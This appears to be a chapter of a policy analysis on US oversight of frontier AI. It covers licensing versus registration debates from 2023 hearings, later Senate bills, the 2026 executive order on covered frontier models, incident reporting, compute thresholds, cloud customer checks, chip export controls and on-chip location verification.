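The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of the order's firm requirements concern the government's own defenses. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 30 days to begin strengthening federal computer systems and to form a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws.

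President Trump's executive order on AI cybersecurity and frontier models requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. The agencies must also design a framework through which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives August 1, 2026, as the deadline for the framework.

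The deadlines bind the agencies, but developers may decline to take part. Those that do take part could offer the government a single day, because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. The order does not specify what should happen if a test finds problems. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, but the order does not provide for telling the public.

The order also covers fewer dangers than the 2023 witnesses discussed. A model becomes "covered" because of its cyber abilities alone, so one that could help someone start a pandemic but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although Alstott and Amodei had stressed biological threats most. Amodei wanted NIST to oversee the whole process, but the order gives it only a consulting role.

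The National Security Agency has knowledge that NIST lacks. The agency's staff know how governments attack computer networks, and they can compare a model's methods with secret ones. For cyber weapons, having the agency test models fits well with Amodei's point that testing should involve the people with the most expertise. But because the comparison methods are secret, the independent researchers whom Chowdhury and Marcus wanted to involve can't check the tests.

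The order does not allow this arrangement to become the system Alstott had described. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

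## Licensing, and whether the government had the authority and staff to run it

In 2023, Sam Altman and Brad Smith asked Congress to have the government license the developers of the most powerful models, and Gregory Allen agreed in writing. Jeff Alstott's plan also amounted to licensing, although his prepared statement did not use the word. President Trump's 2026 order disclaimed the licensing power that these witnesses had asked Congress to create.

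A licensing system also needs staff who can read the applications, understand the models and refuse a large company when necessary. In 2023 no agency was responsible for licensing AI models, and the witnesses who had most recently worked in government doubted that it had enough people with those skills.

### Permission or a list

On June 22, 2023, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, asked witnesses whether the government should license AI developers or only require them to register. According to the committee's record, she described licensing as "giving permission," whereas registration "would allow for the capacity to oversee and prevent harm." She leaned toward registration because Congress often didn't know enough to design a licensing system, and even the people who built large models didn't fully understand them. Registration,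 she said, would let outsiders audit the models while lawmakers learned.

Lofgren was right that mistakes would do less harm under registration than under licensing. A badly designed license could keep a harmless model off the market for months, or give official approval to a dangerous one. If a registration form has the wrong questions, officials can correct it. Any future licensing agency could also use the registry to estimate how many applicants to expect and how often they would release new models.

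But registration doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. If officials learned from the list that a company was about to publish a dangerous model, they would need another law to prevent it. Lofgren's point about black boxes also counts against her own alternative, since registering a developer doesn't help an auditor understand its model.

Rumman Chowdhury, who answered her first, thought a license might make sense above a certain scale of impact, measured for example by the number of people using a product. In her opening statement, she had said she wanted a central technology body to promote "interoperable licensing," presumably meaning licenses that different regulators would recognize.

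Her trigger suits the harms she had studied, because a biased product hurts more people as it spreads. It works badly for weapons, because an agency can't count a model's users before release and a terrorist group needs only one copy. RAND's trigger, training compute, can apply before anyone uses the model, but it would exempt a hiring program that took little compute to train, even if it screens millions of applicants. A government worried about both kinds of harm would need both triggers.

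Dewey Murdick told the committee that *if* Congress was going to license AI software, existing agencies would probably need updated powers and the country might need a new organization. A later commentary from CSET, which he led, made him sound keener on licensing than he had been. It quoted him as saying that the country might need a new organization "to check how AI is being used" and "to license AI software." In the hearing record, the words about licensing come earlier, after the "if," and the jobs he then gives the new organization don't include issuing licenses.

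The investor Shahin Farshchi was more bothered by the government's delay in deciding. While it hesitated between licensing and registration, he said, AI companies were in "the wild west" and didn't know whether training on certain data might be illegal or unethical. He suggested that the government supply data and tell companies to use it. His proposal would have settled a startup's worry about its data but left open who should approve a powerful model trained on it.

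### Who would be in charge

Senator Mitt Romney, a former business executive, told the September hearing that the head of a bank facing several new dangers would first put one person in charge, then have that person hire an expert on each. He asked whether Congress should similarly put an existing department in charge or set up a new one. He hesitated over the Department of Homeland Security because it already had "so much on their plate."

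Alstott agreed with Senator Todd Young that existing agencies could handle most of the areas AI affects. But he saw no agency clearly responsible for stopping an AI likely to kill millions, and he named a new independent agency, Homeland Security, the Department of Energy and BIS as candidates.

Each choice had a drawback that the hearing didn't explore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already grants and refuses export licenses, so its staff know how to run a licensing system. But its authority covers exports, and a model can do great harm without leaving the country.

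The Department of Energy runs national laboratories with powerful computers and long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. It also promotes AI research, and officials who want a technology to succeed may regulate it too leniently. Congress had faced this conflict before with the Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a separate body.

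A new agency could avoid that conflict and have a single clear mission, which both Alstott and Murdick recommended in their closing remarks, but it would have to hire all its staff. Allen's alternative, a new office within an existing agency, could at least use that agency's lawyers, payroll and secure rooms.

Murdick's advice to fund any new organization in stages fits registration better than licensing. A small staff can keep a list of developers from the first day and grow as it learns, but if the law also required it to approve every frontier model from the start, it would either delay the whole industry or approve models without proper review. Congress could have started with registration and added licensing once the agency could handle it, though none of the witnesses laid out such a sequence.

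### The shortage of staff

Allen and Alstott had both left government shortly before they testified. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Allen told Romney that there was "a dramatic shortage of AI talent" and a significant shortage of biosecurity experts. He said he had skilled colleagues, but not nearly enough of them for the program he would design. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center received officers who knew little about AI, it had no crash course to send them on.

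Allen said that BIS, which enforces export controls, had 300 people in all, while Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of memory chips, had reportedly employed 800 people full time for more than two years to develop alternatives to American technology and protect itself from the controls. BIS's budget was also heading for a cut after inflation, only a year after the Biden administration had made export controls central to its policy on both Russia and China. Allen called this "a grave error."

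The comparison is inexact because the Chinese engineers were trying to build things, while American officials were reviewing applications and investigating violations, and a government doesn't need one official for every engineer on the other side. But Yangtze was a single company, and BIS had to track exporters and buyers all over the world. Allen was also right about the budget. Congress gave BIS $191 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so inflation reduced what it could buy.

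A bigger BIS still might not have been able to license AI models. An official who can spot a front company in a shipping document may not know how to test whether a model could help someone create a virus. NIST had staff who understood testing, but it had no experience refusing permission. Alstott wanted one organization with both the technical understanding and the authority to say no, but in late 2026 separate agencies still have them. BIS controls exports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements and can't block a release.

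Alstott suggested that whichever agency was given the job should deal with its shortage of experts "by making friends," drawing on expertise elsewhere in government and in industry. This is quick and cheap, but it means relying on some people who work, or hope to work, for the companies the agency oversees. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would reduce that risk, but they would also exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models. Higher government salaries would help, as would training officials who have never worked for an AI company.

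Murdick thought hiring for cybersecurity was easier than it looked. He told Senator Maggie Hassan that the field needs practical skill at making systems do odd things more than it needs doctorates. Many employers would class people with that skill as nontechnical. An agency that dropped its degree requirements could hire some of them, but they would be less help in judging whether a model could design a pathogen.

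### The proposals in Congress

Senators produced two outlines for licensing frontier models between September 2023 and April 2024. Neither became law, and the bills that followed gave the government less control.

| Date | Measure | Type | Control over release | Who would run it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley framework | Outline for a law | License | New independent body | Not enacted |
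| April 2024 | Romney and colleagues' framework | Proposal | License in several tiers | Four options | Led to the December 2024 bill |
| May 2024 | Senate AI roadmap | Recommendations | None | Existing agencies and committees | No legal force |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Bill | Power to prohibit | New office in the Commerce Department | Not enacted |
| September 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Required testing, but no power to refuse | Department of Energy | Not enacted |

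#### Blumenthal and Hawley

The outline that Senator Blumenthal's office published blurs Lofgren's distinction. Its heading calls for a "licensing regime," but the text below would have companies "register with an independent oversight body." To get a license, a company would have to register and also maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling its data and reporting harmful incidents.

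The outline covered advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It therefore combined the concerns of RAND's witnesses and the civil liberties groups. It also went further than Altman had proposed, since it covered GPT-4, which was already on sale, and he didn't think the models of 2023 needed a license.

The new body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules, which addressed Blumenthal's fear of regulatory capture. But the senators gave no budget or staff numbers, and they didn't explain where the body would find experts who could meet those rules.

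Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill dropped the license and kept the testing, which would supply evidence to guide future oversight, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. They had originally proposed a regulator, but their new bill was closer to the position of Murdick, who had wanted the government to gather information first.

#### Romney's framework and the Senate roadmap

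Romney returned to his question in April 2024, when he and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, Romney said he hoped the framework would be "a starting point for discussion."

The framework was narrower than Blumenthal and Hawley's. It covered only future models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have to notify the government before training such a model and get a license before releasing it. The license would depend only on whether the developer had guarded against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers.

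The license would come in tiers. A developer of a low-risk model could get permission to publish it openly, while a developer of a riskier one might have to limit it to vetted customers or restricted public use. This was a sensible answer to the dispute between Matheny and Delangue over open models, because how widely a company could share a model would depend on its test results. But reviewers would have the harder job of judging which kind of release was safe. Early tests could not even settle whether a model was dangerous, so reviewers might have had little evidence for fine distinctions between tiers.

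The senators listed four possible overseers:

- a committee drawn from several agencies, like the one that reviews foreign purchases of American companies;
- the Commerce Department, using both NIST and BIS;
- the Department of Energy;
- a new agency.

The list did not include Homeland Security, which Alstott had suggested and Romney had worried about. The committee would let the government draw on experts in many departments, but it would also spread responsibility across those departments, and Romney had wanted one person in charge. The Commerce option was more promising because it would combine NIST's knowledge of testing with BIS's experience with licenses.

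AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, mistakenly labels the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) as "enacted." It was a proposal that four senators attached to a letter, and they were still asking for comments on it.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Chuck Schumer and the three senators who had hosted the Insight Forums with him, published its own roadmap on May 15, two days before those comments were due. The roadmap drew on more than 150 participants. The group recommended neither a license nor a new regulator. It encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards, and asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require a test before release.

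The four senators' proposals overlapped with some of Murdick's advice. They wanted committees to look for gaps in how existing laws applied to AI, which was similar to his recommendation to catalog agencies' powers. They also wanted rules to depend on a model's measured abilities and to change as testing improved. One could defend this order because Congress would decide what counted as dangerous before creating an agency to look for it.

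The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked for licensing of the most advanced models and warned that leaving the details to committees might delay legislation until it was too late to be effective. It was right at least about the delay. The roadmap encouraged committees to act in that Congress, which had less than eight months left, but by December 2026 no federal law required a test or a license before release.

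#### The Romney bill

Hassan joined Romney, Reed, Moran and King in turning their framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), on December 19, 2024. Its findings cite the September 2023 hearing that Hassan chaired, where Romney asked who should be in charge. The bill repeats Alstott's warning that the government may lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from general-purpose models.

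Romney had wanted a single person to be responsible, and the bill would create that position. The president would appoint an under secretary of commerce for AI safety, with the Senate's consent, to run a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The under secretary would need national security experience.

The office would design a test for biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Before releasing a covered model, the developer would run the test and send in the results. The under secretary could then open a review lasting up to 90 days, ask for more material, and prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the danger. A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison.

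This was less independent than Alstott's assessments, since the company would run the test on its own model. But the office would write the test and the scoring rules, so the company couldn't choose an easy test. The office would also have to establish, as a baseline, how well a person could create each kind of threat without the model. To do that, officials would have had to settle the disagreement between Alstott and Murdick about what AI added to information that was already public. RAND's own experiment could detect only a large effect, which suggests that this would be hard.

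The bill was also weaker than the April framework, which required a developer to get a license before release. Under the bill, the developer had to test the model and notify the office, and could then release it unless the under secretary prohibited it. Reviews were optional, and the text did not expressly require the developer to wait for one to finish. The commerce secretary could set timelines by regulation. Without such a rule, a company could publish an open model on the tenth day of a 90-day review, and a prohibition on the last day would come too late to stop the release.

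Alstott's plan left unclear what would happen to a model when the evidence was uncertain. The Romney bill would have allowed it. This would have protected companies from a slow or understaffed office, but it could also have allowed models with risks that an overworked office had missed. The bill also included protections for developers that Alstott had not described. The office would have to explain a refusal, give priority to reviewing a corrected model, and report its decisions to Congress each year. A company could appeal to the commerce secretary, who would have 90 days to decide.

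To address the staff shortage, the sponsors proposed letting the office hire up to 50 employees outside the normal civil service rules on hiring and pay, so it could compete a little better with private salaries. Eight agencies, including NIST, BIS and the National Security Agency, would each lend at least one person for a year or more. This would help the office start quickly, but it would take experts away from agencies that already had too few.

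The bill authorized $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. The roadmap had recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defense. The office might not have needed billions to read test results, but $50 million would have been tight if it also had to run large trials with human participants to set its baselines.

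Speed would have been another problem, since a 90-day review of a model like GPT-6 Astra could have ended after its successor was ready.

The bill did not become law, because its sponsors introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney was retiring. AGORA lists it as defunct. It was still the most complete answer any senator gave to the question Romney had asked in 2023, and it came closer than the roadmap to what Alstott wanted.

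### Requests for money and talent

The roadmap was more specific about existing agencies than about regulation. It provided no funds, but it asked the Appropriations Committee to give BIS enough staff for "prompt, effective action," along with modern data software and better computer systems. Allen had also wanted more money and people for BIS. For NIST, the roadmap requested money for AI testing, the AI Safety Institute, and a years-old backlog of building repairs.

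The senators pointed to existing programs as ways to bring technical people into civilian agencies, such as the US Digital Service, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Presidential Management Fellows. They also wanted easier immigration for highly skilled scientists and engineers, as did Murdick and Michèle Flournoy. A president can change such staffing programs quickly. In January 2025 President Trump turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for his campaign to cut federal spending and staff, and the next month he ended the Presidential Management Fellows program.

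Congress can act more dependably for the armed forces because it passes a defense authorization act every year, and members often attach AI measures to it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law this way, as part of the act for fiscal 2021.

One measure the think-tank experts wanted was partly in law before any of them testified. Section 230 of the defense act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019, dealt with careers and training for digital specialists in the Defense Department. Yet Allen and Jack Shanahan told senators in December 2023, four years after the act, that the military still had trouble tracking and promoting people with these skills. In 2024 the roadmap urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to develop digital career paths further, especially for AI.

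The roadmap also called for faster security clearances for AI specialists and laws letting experienced people enter the military at senior ranks. Senior entry would help more than another training course, because a civilian engineer with 15 years' experience is unlikely to start again at the bottom of the officer ranks. These reforms would make the Pentagon better at buying and using AI, but they would not staff a civilian licensing agency unless some of those people later moved there.

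### Incident reporting

Murdick's proposal for incident reports required much less of the government than licensing did. Officials would have to receive reports, sort them and notice patterns, but they wouldn't have to predict what a model might do.

CSET had worked on ways to classify AI failures since 2020 and offered its work with the AI Incident Database as a starting point. The database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Because it relies largely on news coverage, it is useful for visible failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but can miss failures that companies keep out of the news. Murdick therefore wanted mandatory reports as well as voluntary ones.

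Blumenthal and Hawley's outline would have required licensed companies to have a reporting program, and its oversight body would have run a public database of serious incidents. A company that hid a failure could have lost its license, which would have given companies a strong reason to report honestly. But this made reporting depend on licensing, which was much more controversial, and neither became law.

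Representative Deborah Ross, who had questioned Murdick at the June 2023 hearing, introduced a more limited bill in September 2024. It would have had NIST track security flaws in AI systems and study voluntary incident reporting, but it did not become law either.

California and New York went further, giving frontier developers deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. Their laws cover only a few large companies and the most serious events. Murdick had wanted much broader coverage, which would have included cases like the faulty fraud software in Michigan.

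A federal law would also have to define an incident, which is hard. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of an attack serious enough to report. Officials would learn little from an AI law that covered only disasters, but they would receive millions of reports if it covered every wrong answer from a chatbot. Congress could avoid the worst of these problems if it started with a short list of events, such as a stolen model or an agent breaking into a computer system, and added others later.

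Alstott's safe harbor, in which companies and agencies could tell each other about faults, attracted more interest. The roadmap recommended that committees explore a center for sharing information about AI risks between companies and the government. President Trump's AI Action Plan recommended one in July 2025, with a focus on security threats. Companies have reason to like this arrangement because it lets them warn one another without publicly admitting a failure. Because the warnings would not be public, they would do little for people harmed by a faulty system.

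### Licensing without a licensing law

Federal officials effectively limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding rules for frontier AI. ARI called the result "de facto" licensing. That August, ARI (2026) wrote in its proposal for a federal law that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria."

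President Trump's order, signed on June 2, disclaimed any licensing requirement, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes early government access under it as voluntary. Skadden, another law firm, nevertheless advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow up to 30 days for the government to examine a model, and thought the framework could lead to more substantial oversight.

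ARI wants Congress to replace this arrangement, which gives it a reason to describe the arrangement as disorderly. A request is not a license, and OpenAI did eventually release GPT-5.6. But a company that sells to the government and needs its help with chips, power and exports may find such a request hard to refuse. If ARI's account is roughly right, developers faced the delays of licensing without the published test, 90-day limit, explanation and appeal that Romney's bill would have given them. Opponents of licensing had often warned about giving officials too much discretion, but an informal system gives officials more discretion than a statute would.

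Licensing is also legally fragile. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency's authority to control AI has to come from Congress. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, but they still class limits on open release, or on access through a company's servers, as prior restraint. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which blocks publication instead of punishing it afterward. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors much stricter limits on AI development, so the paper's account of these obstacles is more persuasive than it would be from an opponent of regulation. A clear statute would give an agency the authority it needs, but a developer could still challenge the law on free speech grounds.

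Congress was again considering federal rules by then. Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan discussion draft in June would create a national framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, and ARI expected the Senate Commerce Committee to take up legislation that summer. ARI wanted the government to do the independent checking at first, because a private market for auditors did not yet exist. Murdick had asked for investment in such auditors three years earlier.

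The Institute for Security and Technology examined a 2026 proposal that would require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before a model's release. The center could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The center's capacity would therefore limit the value of the tests, and the institute thought the center would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

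## Reporting and controlling computing power

A government that can't test every new model can still find out who is able to train one. In 2023 training a frontier model took thousands of advanced chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and came mostly from Nvidia. RAND's witnesses based four separate proposals on this:

- a reporting requirement for large clusters and training runs;
- a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, which rent out chips;
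- export controls, with some way of tracking where chips go after the sale;
- on-chip controls, which would limit what a chip can do wherever it is.

The main measures that followed are a mixture of orders, rules and bills, and only some of them ever bound anyone.

| Measure | Type | Main duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 (October 2023) | Executive order | Report large training runs and clusters | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
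| Cloud customer rule (January 2024) | Proposed rule | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Unfinished when Trump took office |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Agency rule | License chip exports worldwide | BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026 |
| Chip Security Act (May 2025) | Bill | Build location checks into exported chips | Not in that year's defense act |
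| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Bill | Offer chips to American buyers first | The Senate passed it inside the defense bill; the final act left it out |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bill | Allow controls on renting chips remotely | The House passed it in January 2026 |
| BIS remote access rule (November 2026) | Agency rule | License chips for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | In force since November 19, 2026 |

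### From chips to training runs

A good AI chip of 2023 could in theory do up to about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand chips would then do 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and would take 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to do 10^26.

| Cluster | Chips | Useful operations a second | Time to reach 10^26 |
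|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny's example, April 2023 | 1,000 | 4 × 10^17 | About 8 years |
| Alstott's example, September 2023 | 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 | About 290 days |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 | About 29 days |

Nobody would spend eight years on one training run, because the chips would be obsolete long before it ended. Matheny's April threshold of 1,000 chips would therefore have required reports from many companies and universities that had no chance of reaching 10^26 operations. Those reports could have served as an early warning, since a company with 1,000 chips may buy more. Alstott's threshold of 10,000 chips is close to the smallest cluster on which a company might plausibly have attempted a run of that size.

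Matheny's April threshold for training runs was 10^27 "bit operations," a term he did not define. If each operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the threshold is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. But researchers who compress AI models often multiply the lengths of the two numbers involved, so one 16-bit multiplication counts as 256 bit operations and the threshold is only about 4 × 10^24. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so a company in OpenAI's position would have had to report only under the second definition. If "bit operations" meant ordinary operations, the threshold would be ten times higher than the one Matheny proposed in June.

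The idea behind the unit was sensible. The best chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers can pass 10^26 operations sooner without doing any more useful work. A measure that accounts for the length of the numbers avoids this. For export controls, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.

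### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, about six weeks after Alstott testified. Like Matheny's April proposal, Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to require reports. Its reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 operations, the same figure Matheny had given in June and Alstott in September. RAND staff helped draft the order, which likely explains the match.

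The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring the reports. Developers of covered models had to describe their training plans, say who held the finished model file and how they protected it, and hand over their red-teaming results. Anyone with a covered cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

The order was much more lenient on clusters than Alstott's proposal. It covered only machines in a single data center, linked by fast connections, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold would take 100,000 chips running at 10^15 operations a second each. (The order did not specify numerical precision, so a strict reader could have counted 8-bit operations, which would halve the number of chips needed.) An owner of 50,000 chips could have finished a run of 10^26 operations in about two months without reporting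 the cluster. The developer would still have had to report the training run, but officials would have had no separate record to check that report against.

Alstott also wanted clusters and frontier developers to have good security. The order required developers to describe their protections, but it set no standard for them. The government would see a company's test results, but Section 4.2 gave nobody the power to stop a release, so it adopted the least intrusive part of RAND's program.

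The order went further than RAND's testimony in one respect, setting a threshold of only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Even Matheny's cluster of 1,000 chips could perform that many in about three days. The biotechnology company EvolutionaryScale passed this threshold in 2024 with ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10^24 operations. That was a hundredth of the general threshold, so ESM3 would have been exempt under that threshold alone.

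The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using the act to demand reports from developers. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports and expected it to affect no more than 15 companies.

Critics objected mostly to the legal basis. Congress had passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to help the military get supplies, and critics argued that Biden was stretching it to oversee a commercial technology in peacetime. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. That complaint is weak when applied to the reporting requirement, since 15 of the world's richest technology companies could file a quarterly form without much difficulty. The legal objection is stronger because Congress had never voted on the requirement, and a president who can demand test results under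 a law on military supplies could use the same law to demand much more.

Because Congress had not written the requirement into law, it was also easy to remove. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the instruction to collect reports on training runs and clusters before BIS had finished its permanent rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use it to require reports again. The threshold outlasted the order because states had copied it. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers now report serious incidents to California, but they have no general duty to tell the federal government that a training run is under way.

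### Checking cloud customers

Many AI developers rent their chips, so a register of clusters would mostly list cloud companies. To find out how the chips are used, officials would need to know who the cloud companies' customers are. Alstott wanted the operators of large clusters to check their customers, and Matheny wanted federal contracts to require these checks.

Executive Order 14110 also required a rule on checking customers who rent computing power, but it relied on emergency powers that let a president regulate dealings with foreigners. The rule could therefore cover only foreign customers, and not, for example, an American cult that rented chips to train a dangerous model. RAND's witnesses had wanted checks on all customers.

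The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024. Cloud companies would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, payment method and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the company would have 15 days to tell the department. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to do the same checks.

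Trade groups for cloud and internet companies complained about the cost and the loss of privacy, and warned that foreign customers would switch to suppliers outside the United States. That fear was reasonable for ordinary cloud services, which many foreign companies sell, but less convincing for the largest training runs, because few foreign suppliers had 10,000 of the best chips to rent. A determined foreign developer could also get around the proposal by setting up an American company to sign the contract, or by dividing its work among several cloud providers so that no provider saw a run above the threshold.

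The department had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks came from a different order, which Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. His second administration could therefore have completed that part of the rule without a new order.

### Tracking chips and controlling exports

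At the September 2023 hearing, Senator Romney said others had suggested that the government could see who makes powerful chips and where they go, and restrict their movement. He said he did not know whether this was "a realistic option," according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

The government was already restricting sales through the October 2022 export controls, and Nvidia had responded by designing slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China. The month after the hearing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls and blocked those chips as well, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 17, 2023, exporters also needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going somewhere else. BIS reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026, in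 its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Nvidia was the most prominent opponent of the controls. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and said they had encouraged China to develop its own chips. He was probably right that they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from local suppliers. But Matheny had claimed only that controls would delay China, which they can do even while its chip industry grows.

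Smuggling is a more serious weakness. A license application shows where an exporter says a chip is going, but the buyer can later resell it. In a CNAS report of June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The middle estimate would be enough for 14 of the clusters Alstott wanted companies to report. The wide range suggests that hardly anyone was tracking the chips.

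In January 2025, the Biden administration made its last attempt at a solution, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), close allies would have been exempt from licensing, most other countries could have expected approval, and China and similar countries refusal. It was also the first rule to control exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. Chip companies and several friendly governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

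Senator Jim Banks of Indiana proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Nvidia said it already served its American customers first and that the bill would restrict competition. Amazon and Microsoft, which stood to get easier access to scarce chips, supported the bill. The final defense act, which passed in December, did not include it.

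BIS adopted a milder version of the same idea the next month, when it loosened the controls. It began to review license applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of refusing them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes this screening as a way to keep foreign militaries and other banned parties from using the chips remotely.

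The volume cap and the laboratory tests are fairly easy to enforce because they apply before the chips leave the United States. The screening depends on a Chinese company reporting honestly on customers that may include the Chinese government. In April 2023, Matheny recommended a tougher approach, licensing harmless uses of chips "that can be remotely throttled if need be." American officials could then have slowed the chips down if they caught a buyer cheating. The government had no such power over the chips it began approving in 2026.

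### Controls inside the chip

Matheny listed on-chip controls under "moon shots," his term for ambitious research that might fail. Senator Hassan wanted hardware that would run only safe AI, and Murdick was right to tell her that there was no clear way yet to build it. A chip multiplies large grids of numbers in much the same way whether the model is reading an X-ray or designing a virus, so it has no obvious means of distinguishing the two uses. Researchers also can't yet define a safe system precisely enough to build the definition into a circuit.

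Simpler controls looked more practical. In January 2024 a CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, argued that AI chips already had many of the necessary parts, such as a secret key that identifies the chip and a check that it runs only approved software. RAND researchers published two designs the same month. In one, a chip would periodically need a new digital license to keep working at full speed. In the other, a chip would exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of others, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into a large cluster. Neither design required judging whether a model was safe. Both would have to withstand tampering by an owner with plenty of time, money and skilled engineers, and nobody had shown that they could.

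The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced in May 2025, would require, within six months of passage, that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before companies could export them. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it.

One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the computer measures the delay. No signal can travel more than 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. If the trusted computer is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. A smuggler could make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key.

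Nvidia campaigned against building such features into chips. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, the company argued that a hidden control would help hackers and hostile governments. It also needed to reassure customers, because Chinese regulators had summoned it a few days earlier to explain whether its chips contained such controls.

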